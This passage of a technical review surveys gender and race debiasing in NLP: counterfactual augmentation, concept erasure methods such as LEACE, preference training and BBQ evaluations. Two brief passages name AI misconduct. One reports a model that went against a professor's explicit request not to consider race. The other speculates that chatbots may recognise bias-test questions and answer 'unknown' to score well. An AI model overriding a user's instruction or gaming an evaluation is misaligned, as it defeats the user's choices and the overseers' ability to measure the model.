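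| Placeholders for names | 66.4 | 73.5 | 51.2 | 86.3 | 70.3 |
| Placeholders and debiased embeddings | 66.5 | 67.2 | 59.3 | 81.4 | 82.3 |
| Placeholders and swapped copies | 66.2 | 65.1 | 59.2 | 86.5 | 83.7 |
| All three | 66.3 | 63.9 | 62.8 | 81.3 | 83.4 |

Swapping with placeholders reduced the Type 1 gap from 26.6 points to 5.9. Adding debiased embeddings reduced it to 1.1, which was no longer statistically significant. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by 1.4 points, nearly all of it from replacing the names.

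The system's average on the Type 1 puzzles barely improved, from 62.7 to 63.4, because it lost 12 points on sentences where the stereotype had pointed to the right answer and gained 13 where the stereotype had misled it. On a separate set of test sentences, the gaps also nearly closed, but the Type 2 average fell from 82.9 to 78.2, a drop that does not show up in the OntoNotes score.

Lu and colleagues tested the same neural system with a different measure. They changed "he" to "she" in sentences such as "The doctor ran because he is late" and recorded how much the system's score for linking the pronoun to the job changed. Adding gender-swapped copies to the training data reduced this bias by 66%, debiasing the embeddings reduced it by 32%, and doing both reduced it by 83%, with almost no change in accuracy. A large improvement is unsurprising because the test makes the same kind of swap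 as the training data. They also found that gender bias grew as the loss fell in ordinary training, which suggests that stereotypes helped the models fit the data.

In ordinary text the bias has less effect, because there are usually other clues. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders in OntoNotes test documents, the neural system's score dropped by only half a point. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) found a related pattern in newer models, which rely more on stereotypes when a text contains language learners' mistakes. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on puzzles like those in WinoBias with such mistakes added, after removing every puzzle with an explicit gender word or a WinoBias occupation. On flawed text, this model relied less on stereotypes than one fine-tuned on clean puzzles. Some of what WinoBias measures may therefore be poor comprehension,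 which gender swapping does not address.

### What to do about names

Replacing names with placeholders keeps the swapped sentences consistent, but real documents contain names. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) notes that a system trained this way can still encounter the usual associations between names and gender when people use it.

Lu and colleagues instead left gendered words unchanged when those words referred to a named person, so that Queen Elizabeth would not become "he". Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) showed in *It's All in the Name* how this can backfire. If a text calls Tom a powerful executive and then refers to him as "he", the swapped copy still has "he", so the corpus now links "he" with "executive" twice.

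Their solution was to swap the names too. They paired 2,500 male first names with 2,500 female ones from US social security records, matching each pair on how common the names were and how strongly each was associated with one gender. They matched on frequency because if a rare name like "Sybil" replaced every "James", it would appear mostly in passages written about men and become a new signal for them. They also swapped each document with probability one half instead of adding a copy, which keeps the corpus at its original size and its word frequencies more natural.

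Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested these changes on word embeddings trained on news and Wikipedia. They looked for indirect bias, such as a link between "football" and "business" that exists only because both words often appear near masculine ones. Paired names reduced gender clustering among the most biased words by 49%. Direct associations were harder to remove. On Wikipedia, a measure of the link between gender and art or maths (0 means no link) fell from 1.64 to 1.58 with plain swapping and to 1.05 with paired names.

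### Where swapping fails

English marks gender on few words, so a dictionary can cover most of them. In Spanish, making "el ingeniero alemán es muy experto" ("the German engineer is very skilled") feminine changes four words, giving "la ingeniera alemana es muy experta". *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues, 2019) presents software that analyses a sentence's grammar, changes the gender of one noun, works out which other words must agree with it, and generates their new forms. It got 90% of word forms right in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew.

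They then trained language models on Wikipedia text in four languages and compared the probabilities of the masculine and feminine forms of phrases such as "the good engineer". Their method reduced stereotyping by an average factor of 2.5, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. Plain word swapping led the Spanish model to rate the ungrammatical "el ingeniera bueno" as more likely than the correct "el ingeniero bueno".

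The improved software still made mistakes. In "él es un ingeniero y escritor" ("he is an engineer and a writer"), it could change the gender of "ingeniero" but not "escritor", because it failed to detect that both nouns described the same person.

A swap can also produce a sentence that is grammatical but false. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of how language models prioritise emergency patients, compared cases that differed only in gender and name. The researchers had to exclude 22 cases that involved pregnancy or conditions of organs such as the ovaries or prostate. Word lists also create odd text. The list in *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) pairs "manager" with "manageress" and "hunter" with "huntress". Few people now write "manageress", so this swap does little to associate women with the ordinary word "manager".

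Many attributes have no convenient word pairs. Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) note in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* that developers have left "Black" and "white" off their lists because the words often describe colours. Age is harder still, since "I was born 25 years ago" gives a person's age without any word a dictionary could match.

### Learned rewriting

Qian and colleagues replaced the dictionary with a 406-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on human rewrites. They had 524 crowd workers produce the training data, 98,583 pairs of texts that differ in a person's gender, race or age. The model takes a text, the word to change and a target group, and rewrites everything that refers to the same person as that word.

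One test sentence was "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek before sliding in next to her". The last "her" refers to the friend and should stay. AugLy, a rule-based tool, produced "kiss him friends cheek" and changed the last "her" to "him". The learned rewriter produced "his friends cheek" and kept the last "her".

They used it to rewrite the training text of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and trained a new version, FairBERTa. One test measured how often the model gave significantly different probabilities to sentences about different groups. For gender, the figure fell from 36.1% to 19.9% with a small training corpus, but only from 40.6% to 35.7% with one ten times larger. For age, it rose from 36.4% to 41.7% with the larger corpus. Average performance on six standard language tasks did not get worse.

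A rewrite with better grammar can still be false. The rewriter turned Queen Victoria into a "King Victor" who never existed, which would be a problem in training data for a fact-checker. Qian and colleagues' method also weakens every association with a group, whether or not it is harmful. Sometimes the label should change along with the text, because under definitions of hate speech that cover only marginalised groups, an attack on women may no longer count as hate speech once it is rewritten to be about men.

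### Why balanced data can still give unbalanced predictions

Suppose a developer balances the data perfectly. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tested this with images, where models learn to label objects (the COCO dataset) or activities (imSitu). They removed pictures until each label appeared about equally often with men and women. They then trained a second model to guess a person's gender from the labels alone. Their measure of bias amplification is

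Δ = λ_M(a) − λ_D(a)

where λ_M(a) is the percentage of correct guesses from the predictions of a model with accuracy a. λ_D(a) is the percentage from the true labels, after adding enough random errors to bring them down to the same accuracy.

| | Amplification, original data | Amplification, balanced data | F1, original data | F1, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 9.93 | 10.37 | 53.75 | 42.89 |
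| imSitu | 20.47 | 21.63 | 40.11 | 33.94 |

Balancing did not reduce amplification, and the smaller datasets made the models less accurate. The size of the amplification is somewhat uncertain because the second model received detailed scores for the predictions but only yes-or-no values for the true labels. This difference was present both before and after balancing, so it does not explain why balancing failed to help.

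Wang and colleagues suggest that the models use unlabelled features. If children often appear in cooking pictures, a model may learn to associate children with cooking. Women appear with children more often than men do, so the model will label more women than men as cooking, even though it was trained on equal numbers of male and female cooks.

Gender swapping in text has the same weakness, because it leaves in other words that correlate with gender. Suppose a company used to reject women who listed netball on their CVs. Copying a rejected CV and changing "she" to "he" adds a second rejected netball player to the training data, so the model can still learn to mark down netball, and therefore women who play it.

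Wang and colleagues had more success with adversarial training, which trains a second model to predict gender from the main model's internal representations and trains the main model to prevent this. Amplification fell to 4.57 on COCO and 6.63 on imSitu, while F1 fell by 1.2 and 2.3 points, respectively.

### Balanced data written by language models

Since 2025 several teams have used large language models to produce more natural counterfactuals. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) swap the gendered words, then use Llama-3-8B to rephrase each sentence with more context. They measure the smaller target model's uncertainty about each sentence's meaning, discard the sentences with the highest uncertainty, and fine-tune the model on the rest. Across five models, they report less bias than with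 plain swapping and better preserved language ability. The largest of the five had only about one billion parameters.

More natural text does not always reduce bias more than plain gender swapping does. In a small classification experiment, *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025) found that examples written by a language model cut the accuracy gap between genders from 7.2 to 1.9 percentage points. Plain swapping cut it to 0.7 points, though with lower overall accuracy.

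*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) evaluated the effects on the data and on the models separately. The researchers made a dataset less biased, then fine-tuned three models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on it. The models' scores changed inconsistently on established bias benchmarks but improved more clearly on a sentence-completion test that the researchers had designed. A developer who checks only the dataset could therefore report an improvement that users of the model would not notice.

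Changing the pre-training text gave a more consistent result. *Rewriting History* (2025) swapped the pronouns in pre-training documents that mentioned stereotyped jobs. This narrowed the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences for both male- and female-stereotyped jobs, at both model sizes tested. A short round of fine-tuning may use too little text to outweigh what a model has already learned, but these studies used different models and tests, so comparing them cannot confirm this.

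## Training a classifier not to encode gender: predicting jobs from biographies

Gender-swapped copies still contain words that tend to go with one gender, such as "netball" on a CV. During training, developers can try to remove gender more thoroughly by stripping it from the representation, the list of numbers a model uses to encode a text. Researchers have tested this idea most often on the task of predicting people's jobs from short biographies.

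### The Bias in Bios task

Software that reads candidates' websites for recruiters to find out what the candidates do can make different errors for women and men. To measure this difference, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl in *Bias in Bios* (2019). They searched for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. The job title became the label, and the classifier saw only the text after that first sentence. The data cover 28 jobs, from professor (118,400 biographies) to rapper (1,406). They inferred gender from pronouns, so the task includes only women and men.

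They trained three classifiers, one using word counts, one using averaged word embeddings and one using a neural network. For each job they calculated the true-positive-rate gap, here the share of women in the job whom the classifier recognised minus the share of men. The gap tended to rise with the percentage of women in the job, with a correlation between 0.82 and 0.86 for the three classifiers, where 1 would be a perfect straight line.

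Surgeons show what this does to a pool of candidates. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. The word-count classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones, so the share of women among the surgeons it found was

(0.146 × 0.545) / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) = 0.116

A recruiter who relied on this classifier would start with a pool that was 14.6% women and end with one that was 11.6% women. De-Arteaga and colleagues also simulated ten rounds in which the people the classifier recognised in one round became the pool for the next, and the minority's share kept shrinking.

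Deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" left accuracy about the same and made the gaps smaller, but they still correlated with the gender make-up of the job, at 0.71 to 0.74. A neural network could still guess gender correctly from the edited biographies 68.2% of the time, in a sample where chance was 50%. Words such as "husband" and "mother" revealed it, and too many words correlate with gender to delete them all.

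### Subtracting a gender direction

Another approach is to edit the numbers that represent words instead of the words themselves. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) did this in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, using word embeddings trained on Google News that represent each word as a list of 300 numbers. Words with similar uses have similar lists, and the difference between two lists often captures a relationship. "Man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen", but also to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker".

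Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs such as "she" and "he", subtracted one member of each pair from the other, and calculated the direction that these differences had most in common. They called this the gender direction, g, and gave it length 1. From each word w that ought to be neutral, they subtracted the part that lies along g:

w′ = w − (w · g) g

The dot in w · g means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. They then rescaled w′ to length 1.

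In an invented example with two numbers per word, "she" is (0.8, 0.6), "he" is (−0.8, 0.6) and "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8). "She" minus "he" is (1.6, 0), so g is (1, 0).

| | Vector for "nurse" | Similarity to "she" | Similarity to "he" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0 |
| After subtracting 0.6 × g | (0, 0.8) | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| After rescaling | (0, 1) | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Words such as "queen" keep their gender component. A further step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that "babysit" is equally close to both. Crowd workers judged 19% of 150 automatically generated "she"–"he" analogies to be stereotyped before the edit, and 6% after it. Scores on standard tests of embedding quality hardly changed.

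However, the edit removes one direction out of 300. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, pointed out that "nurse" may no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". They took the 1,000 words that had been most strongly gendered and sorted them into two clusters by similarity alone. The clusters matched the words' original gender associations 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 gendered words, and it recovered the original association for 88.9% of 4,000 others.

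These were the most gendered words in the vocabulary, so the figures overstate how much gender information remains in an average word. But these words also matter most for a CV screener. If a screener learned from past decisions to mark down a few words typical of women's CVs, it could also mark down their neighbours in the embedding space, even without using the word "she".

### Adversarial training

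Bolukbasi and colleagues had to say in advance where gender was. Adversarial training, which Wang and colleagues used on their image models, leaves that search to a second model. The method has three parts:

- an encoder h, which turns a text x into a representation h(x)
- a task classifier c, which predicts the label y, such as a job, from h(x)
- an adversary a, which predicts the protected attribute z from h(x)

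Training pursues two objectives at once, where L is the loss:

Adversary: minimise L(a(h(x)), z)

Encoder and task classifier: minimise L(c(h(x)), y) − λ L(a(h(x)), z)

The minus sign means the encoder's loss falls when the adversary makes mistakes. The number λ sets the weight of the adversary's loss relative to the task loss.

If the adversary does no better than chance, the attribute seems to be gone. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, checked this on tweets. Their models predicted whether a tweet had originally contained a happy or a sad emoji, and the adversary predicted the author's race, which an earlier program had estimated from location and wording. After training, they froze the encoder and trained an "attacker", a new predictor with the same design as the adversary, on its representations.

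| | Accuracy on the emoji task | Attacker's accuracy on race (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 67.4% | 64.5% |
| One adversary | 64.7% | 56.0% |
| Five adversaries | 63.8% | 54.8% |

The single adversary's accuracy was about 49% when the attacker reached 56%. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker reached 59.7%. The encoder probably learns only to defeat the adversary it currently faces, and can keep the information in a form that this adversary has not learned to detect. Elazar and Goldberg ruled out simple memorisation, because an attacker could recover race even from the tweets used in training.

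Making the adversary stronger helped only up to a point. With λ = 5 or with ten adversaries, the model failed to learn the emoji task at all. Adversarial training removes some information, but measuring how much requires training a new attacker, because the original adversary's score is misleading.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, combined the two ideas. Their method learns from data which directions reveal gender, as an adversary does, and then removes them by subtraction. It works on the representations of an encoder that has already been trained:

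1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender. Such a classifier multiplies each number in the representation x by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off. Call the list of weights w.
2. Remove the part of every representation that lies along w: x′ = x − [(w · x) / (w · w)] w. Now w · x′ = 0 for every text, so this classifier gives everyone the same answer. The vectors for which w · x = 0 form the "nullspace" of w, which gives the method its name.
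3. Train a new gender classifier on the edited representations and remove its direction too. Repeat until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the larger group.
4. Retrain the job classifier on the result.

The repetition matters because gender is spread over many directions. In a test on word embeddings, a linear classifier could tell male-associated from female-associated words perfectly. Removing ten directions based on pairs such as "she" and "he" reduced its accuracy to 80.7%, while removing ten learned directions reduced it to 54.4%. After 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network, which is not limited to weighted sums, still reached 85.0%.

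For the biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each gender classifier on people in one randomly chosen job. The true-positive-rate gap compares men and women in the same job, and it can be possible to predict gender from the representations among nurses even when it isn't across the whole dataset. To summarise the gaps in one number, they squared the gap for each of the 28 jobs, averaged the squares and took the square root.

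| How the text was encoded | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 |
| Word embeddings | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| BERT | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |

The method roughly halved the gap for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and for the embeddings, but it lowered accuracy by five to six points.

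Removing an attribute lowers accuracy more when the attribute is closely linked to the label. Ravfogel and colleagues also tried the emoji task with data in which 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English. The gap fell from 0.45 to 0.15, while accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Much of the original accuracy presumably came from using dialect to predict the label.

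### LEACE and its guarantee

Removing hundreds of directions also removes useful information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reported that a single projection, along the line between the two groups' average vectors, blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds did and changed the word embeddings less.

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why the averages matter. A linear predictor's average output for women depends only on the average representation of women, and likewise for men. If the two averages are identical, linear predictors have nothing to work with. If they differ, some linear predictor can exploit the difference. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the averages equal in three steps:

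1. Subtract the overall average, then rescale the data so that they vary equally in every direction and no two directions are correlated. Statisticians call this whitening.
2. Remove every direction that is correlated with the attribute. With two groups there is only one, the line between their averages.
3. Undo the rescaling and add the overall average back.

As a formula, with μ for the overall average, W for the whitening, W⁺ for its reversal and P for the projection onto the directions to be removed:

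r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Many linear edits would make the averages equal. Belrose and colleagues proved that this one changes the representations least, measured by average squared distance.

After the edit, no linear predictor of gender has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, which gives the same answer for everyone, such as "54% likely to be a man". This guarantee covers only linear predictors, but it holds for every convex loss, including the standard losses for training classifiers. It is exact for the data used to calculate the edit and approximate for new people.

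On biographies encoded with BERT, LEACE reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when Belrose and colleagues refitted the job classifier to the edited representations, accuracy recovered to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the reduction. A company that downloads edited representations and trains its own classifier on them should expect results closer to the second set.

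Nullspace projection left a gap of 0.095 even after refitting, but it lost more accuracy. This may be because Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 gender classifiers for BERT and trained each on biographies from a single job, whereas LEACE removed one direction for the whole dataset.

### Why erasure does not guarantee fair decisions

The guarantee concerns average scores, but employers decide with a cut-off. Suppose a screener gives three women scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and three men 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Both groups average 0.5, so LEACE's guarantee holds. If the employer invites everyone above 0.7, one man gets an interview and no woman does. Belrose and colleagues call equal average scores "statistical parity", but this is weaker than demographic parity in the invitations.

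Hiding gender across all jobs can also conflict with hiding it within each job. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that when a label (here, the job) is associated with an attribute (gender), linear erasure cannot do both unless the representation also loses its linear information about the label. Their proof covers two labels and two groups, such as two jobs and two genders.

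Imagine equal numbers of surgeons and nurses, where 80% of the surgeons are men and 80% of the nurses are women. A linear score for "surgeon" averages 1 for surgeons and 0 for nurses, whatever their gender. It treats men and women in the same job alike, but men average 0.8 overall and women 0.2, simply because more of the men are surgeons. LEACE forces those overall averages to be equal. If the score is still to separate surgeons from nurses by one point within each gender, women must now score 0.6 points higher than men in the same job:

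Women's average = 0.2 × 1.6 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.8

Men's average = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

The edit has created a gender difference within each job. This is overcorrection, in which a debiasing measure introduces a new error or a bias in the opposite direction. In this example, it can be avoided only if the score stops distinguishing surgeons from nurses.

He and colleagues propose a variant, TC-LEACE, that removes the differences between groups within each label but keeps those that exist only because the labels have different group make-ups. For job prediction, this would mean erasing what distinguishes female from male surgeons while allowing the representation to show that someone is a surgeon, and therefore probably a man. This better matches the true-positive-rate gap, which also compares people in the same job. Ravfogel and colleagues took an early step in this direction by training within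 one job at a time.

The evidence for TC-LEACE comes from images. In a test on chest X-rays, the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute to hide was a chest tube. With TC-LEACE, linear classifiers regained most of the performance they had lost with LEACE. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the tube was about as detectable as it was after LEACE. No one has tested whether TC-LEACE would narrow the gaps in Bias in Bios.

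### Blocking nonlinear predictors

Linear guarantees also offer little protection against neural networks. In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment, a neural network still recovered gender from the representation 85% of the time. Belrose and colleagues conjectured that no practical edit could stop every nonlinear predictor without destroying useful information, unless the developer knows in detail how the data were generated.

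Several teams have since tried to block nonlinear predictors. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) aims to match the groups' whole distributions, whereas LEACE matches only their averages. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) examines how much usefulness a representation loses as these predictors are blocked. Both papers use Bias in Bios as a test.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (October 2026) argues that earlier nonlinear methods give only limited guarantees. It trains an encoder to produce a representation that is statistically independent of the attribute, here gender. It also trains a decoder to rebuild the original from that representation plus the attribute, so the encoder has to keep the other information. The paper derives a guarantee against nonlinear predictors from the two conditions together.

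Even perfect erasure of this kind would not resolve the conflict between the surgeon and nurse cases. He and colleagues also proved a version of their result for full statistical independence: if a representation carries no information about gender overall but does carry information about a job that is associated with gender, then it must reveal something about gender to anyone who knows the person's job.

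### Erasing information or penalising unfair results

Developers can also leave the representation alone and add a fairness penalty to the training loss. For job prediction, it could take this form:

Total loss = task loss + λ × Σ (p̄(women, y) − p̄(men, y))²

Here p̄(women, y) is the average probability that the model gives to the correct job y for women who hold it, and the sum runs over all jobs. The penalty uses probabilities instead of true-positive rates because those rates count yes-or-no answers, and a small change to the model's parameters usually leaves the count unchanged, which gives no signal about which way to adjust them. With λ = 0 this is ordinary training, and a larger λ reduces the difference between genders but allows more errors.

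The two approaches rest on different ideas of fairness. Ravfogel and colleagues wanted decisions to be "oblivious" to gender. A penalty allows the model to keep information about gender, and even to use it, as long as the results for women and men are similar. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that using this information need not produce a gap, since their neural network gave weight to the word "women" even for jobs where it recognised women and men equally well. In Kusner and colleagues' car insurance example, an insurer that erased race would lose the information it needed to stop overcharging one group.

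Erasure has the advantage when a developer does not know how others will use the representation, because one edit applies to every linear classifier later built on it. A penalty covers one classifier and one measure of fairness, and it can fail on new data if the model has matched the two groups only on its training examples. For a company that trains one job classifier and cares about the true-positive-rate gap, the penalty seems more direct, because it targets that gap, while erasure reduces it only as a side effect. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that their erasure method is not designed to ensure any particular fairness measure.

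Both approaches normally require the developer to know the gender of the people in the training data, which many companies do not record. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) tries to erase gender information using text from people's profiles instead of gender labels. In a test based on display names from online forums, its most effective version cut the true-positive-rate gap on Stack Overflow from 4.5 to 1.5 points, while accuracy fell from 69.7% to 68.0%. On another forum, Super User, this version narrowed the gap only from 6.0 to 5.4 points, and a simpler version widened it to 7.3.

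## Training chatbots on preferences and written principles

Developers can count a job classifier's mistakes for women and for men because each biography has one correct label, but a chatbot's answer to an open question has no such label. Developers therefore use preference training, in which a judge picks the better of two answers and training makes the chatbot more likely to produce answers like it. If the judges mark down answers that stereotype people, the chatbot should learn to give fewer of them.

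### How preference training works

The process has three steps:

1. The chatbot writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A judge picks the better one. The judge can be a person, or a model that follows a written principle such as "prefer the answer that does not rely on stereotypes".
3. Training changes the chatbot's parameters so that the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

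In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a "reward model" to give answers scores that predict the judges' choices, and then train the chatbot to earn high scores. Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, uses a set of principles written by people. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) describes how the model first determines whether its own answers violate the principles, and the developers then train it to avoid such violations.

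*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a version that needs no separate reward model. Take an invented pair. The prompt x is "A Nigerian colleague is joining my team. Any advice?" The preferred answer y⁺ suggests introducing him to everyone, and the rejected answer y⁻ suggests keeping an eye on the petty cash. The loss for this pair is

Loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ] )

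- π(y|x) is the probability that the chatbot in training gives to answer y after prompt x.
- π_ref(y|x) is the probability from a frozen copy of the chatbot, made before this training began.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
- β controls how closely the chatbot stays to the frozen copy. The default in *Direct Preference Optimization* is 0.1.

In words, the first logarithm measures how much more likely the preferred answer has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. The loss falls as the first pulls ahead of the second. With β = 0.1, the pair above gives these values:

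| Stage | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Unchanged | Unchanged | 0.693 |
| After some training | Twice as likely | Half as likely | 0.626 |
| After much more | 100 times as likely | One hundredth as likely | 0.335 |

A larger β makes the loss level off sooner, so training tends to keep the chatbot closer to where it started. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as simpler to implement and more stable than RLHF. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the method still turns the judges' preferences into a reward, because the change in the probability the chatbot gives a response serves as the score.

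The formula has no term for a group or a stereotype. The chatbot learns about both only from the pairs, and it has to generalise from examples like the Nigerian colleague to millions of prompts that no judge has seen. If the judges miss a stereotype or share it, the chatbot will learn it through the same loss.

### The BBQ benchmark

Researchers often measure the result with the Bias Benchmark for QA, or BBQ, which Cho and colleagues used to test models trained on synthetic stories. *BBQ* (2021) contains 58,492 multiple-choice questions built from handwritten templates, each inspired by a documented bias. They cover nine attributes, including age, religion, disability and social class. Each question comes with two kinds of context:

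- **Ambiguous:** A grandson and his grandfather are trying to book an Uber outside a Walmart. Who was not comfortable using the phone? The text doesn't settle the matter, so the correct answer is "can't be determined".
- **Clear:** The text adds that the grandson was struggling with the app and hardly listening to his grandfather's advice. The correct answer is now the grandson.

A second question about the same scene asks who was giving the other a chance to learn. This identifies models that tend to name the older person whatever the question.

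To calculate the bias score, leave out the "unknown" answers and let p be the share of the rest that fit the stereotype. Then

Score on clear questions = 2p − 1

A score of 1 means every answer fits the stereotype, −1 means every answer goes against it, and 0 means the answers lean neither way. For ambiguous questions, researchers such as Cho and colleagues multiply the score by (1 − accuracy), which gives a model credit for declining to guess.

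Because of that term, models that behave differently can also get the same score. Suppose one model answers "unknown" to 90 of 100 ambiguous questions and follows the stereotype in eight of the other ten. It scores 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Another answers "unknown" to only 40 and follows the stereotype in 33 of the other 60, so it scores 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The bias score is therefore hard to interpret without accuracy, since it can't distinguish a model that rarely guesses but usually follows the stereotype when it does from one that guesses often with only a slight lean towards the stereotype.

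### Anthropic's 2023 experiment

Ganguli and colleagues, at Anthropic, used BBQ to study how bias changes with model size and the amount of preference training. They trained chatbots of eight sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, and saved versions of each after between 50 and 1,000 steps of RLHF. They asked the questions in three ways: plainly, with a request to avoid stereotypes, and with that request plus a prompt to reason about how to avoid bias before answering.

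When the prompt contained only the question, the bias score on ambiguous questions stayed near zero up to 22 billion parameters, then jumped to about 0.20. Larger models were also better at following a request to avoid bias. At 175 billion parameters, the request cut the score by about 43%, and the request combined with reasoning cut it by about 84%. More RLHF lowered the score in all three conditions, most of all when the prompt included the request without the reasoning.

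Bias was already low for gender, race and sexual orientation. Ganguli and colleagues suspect this is because the people who tried to provoke bad answers while collecting the feedback data focused on those topics. If so, preference training removes the stereotypes data collectors think to try and does less to reduce bias on attributes they overlook.

They also tested which pronoun the models choose in sentences such as one about a nurse whose shift is ending. Without special instructions, the probability of a female pronoun correlated with women's share of each occupation at about 0.6 for every model size. When the largest model was asked to avoid stereotypes and reason first, the correlation fell close to zero, mostly because the model chose "their". When it was given the employment statistics and told to match them, the correlation rose close to 1. Extra RLHF made no clear difference in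 this test. A sentence in the prompt was enough to switch the model between two conflicting definitions of fairness that Gallegos and colleagues describe.

The last test asked whether a law professor should admit a student to a popular class, and varied only the student's race. After 50 steps of RLHF, the largest model, when asked not to consider race, was 15 percentage points less likely to recommend a Black student than an otherwise identical white one. The gap closed at about 600 steps, and by 1,000 steps the model favoured Black students by 10 points. This preference went against the professor's request, though some people would defend it as a remedy for past injustice.

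The experiment began at 50 steps, so it did not include a model with no preference training. Ganguli and colleagues concluded from it that the ability to correct bias on request appears at 22 billion parameters, but *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) argues that smaller models have it too.

### BBQ scores since then

BBQ detects little bias in later chatbots. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 correctly answered "not enough info" to BBQ's ambiguous questions 98% of the time.

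Developers publish their own test results in system cards. Anthropic reports in these cards that Claude Sonnet 5 performs much like its predecessors on prompts about bias, as do Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) tested three recent small commercial models on ambiguous questions, mostly from BBQ. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 98% correctly with a bias score of 0.02, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 97% with a score of 0.06, and GPT-5-mini 89% with a score of 0.12.

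These scores could mean that preference training has removed the stereotypes, or that chatbots have learned to recognise a question about a stereotype and answer "unknown". BBQ's questions name the groups and always offer a correct option, so its scores are not enough to show which explanation is right.

### Word associations

Psychologists have a similar problem because people may hide their prejudices in a survey. The Implicit Association Test (IAT) instead measures how quickly people respond. Participants sort words and faces with two keys, and most respond faster when "pleasant" shares a key with white faces than when it shares one with Black faces.

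Bai and colleagues adapted the idea for chatbots. Their prompt gives two names or group labels and a shuffled list of words, and asks the chatbot to write one of the labels after each word. For "girl" and "boy" with a list of school subjects, the score is

Bias = (share of girl's words that are humanities) + (share of boy's words that are sciences) − 1

In one run, GPT-4 assigned seven subjects to a girl and seven to a boy. Five of the girl's were humanities and five of the boy's were sciences, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. Given the words "black" and "white" and a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black", for the maximum score of 1.

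Bai and colleagues ran the test on eight chatbots, all trained with RLHF, for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found bias in 19. The larger models tended to show more of it. The chatbots refused none of these prompts, which suggests that the training had not taught them to treat word sorting as sensitive. Because the study tested only finished chatbots, its results show that the associations remain after preference training, but not how much the training weakened them.

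Another test examined whether the stereotypes affected decisions. For example, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to suggest Julia for the wedding workshop. Across the eight chatbots, decisions disadvantaged the marginalised group for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though the bias was weaker than in the word associations.

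### Reasoning effort

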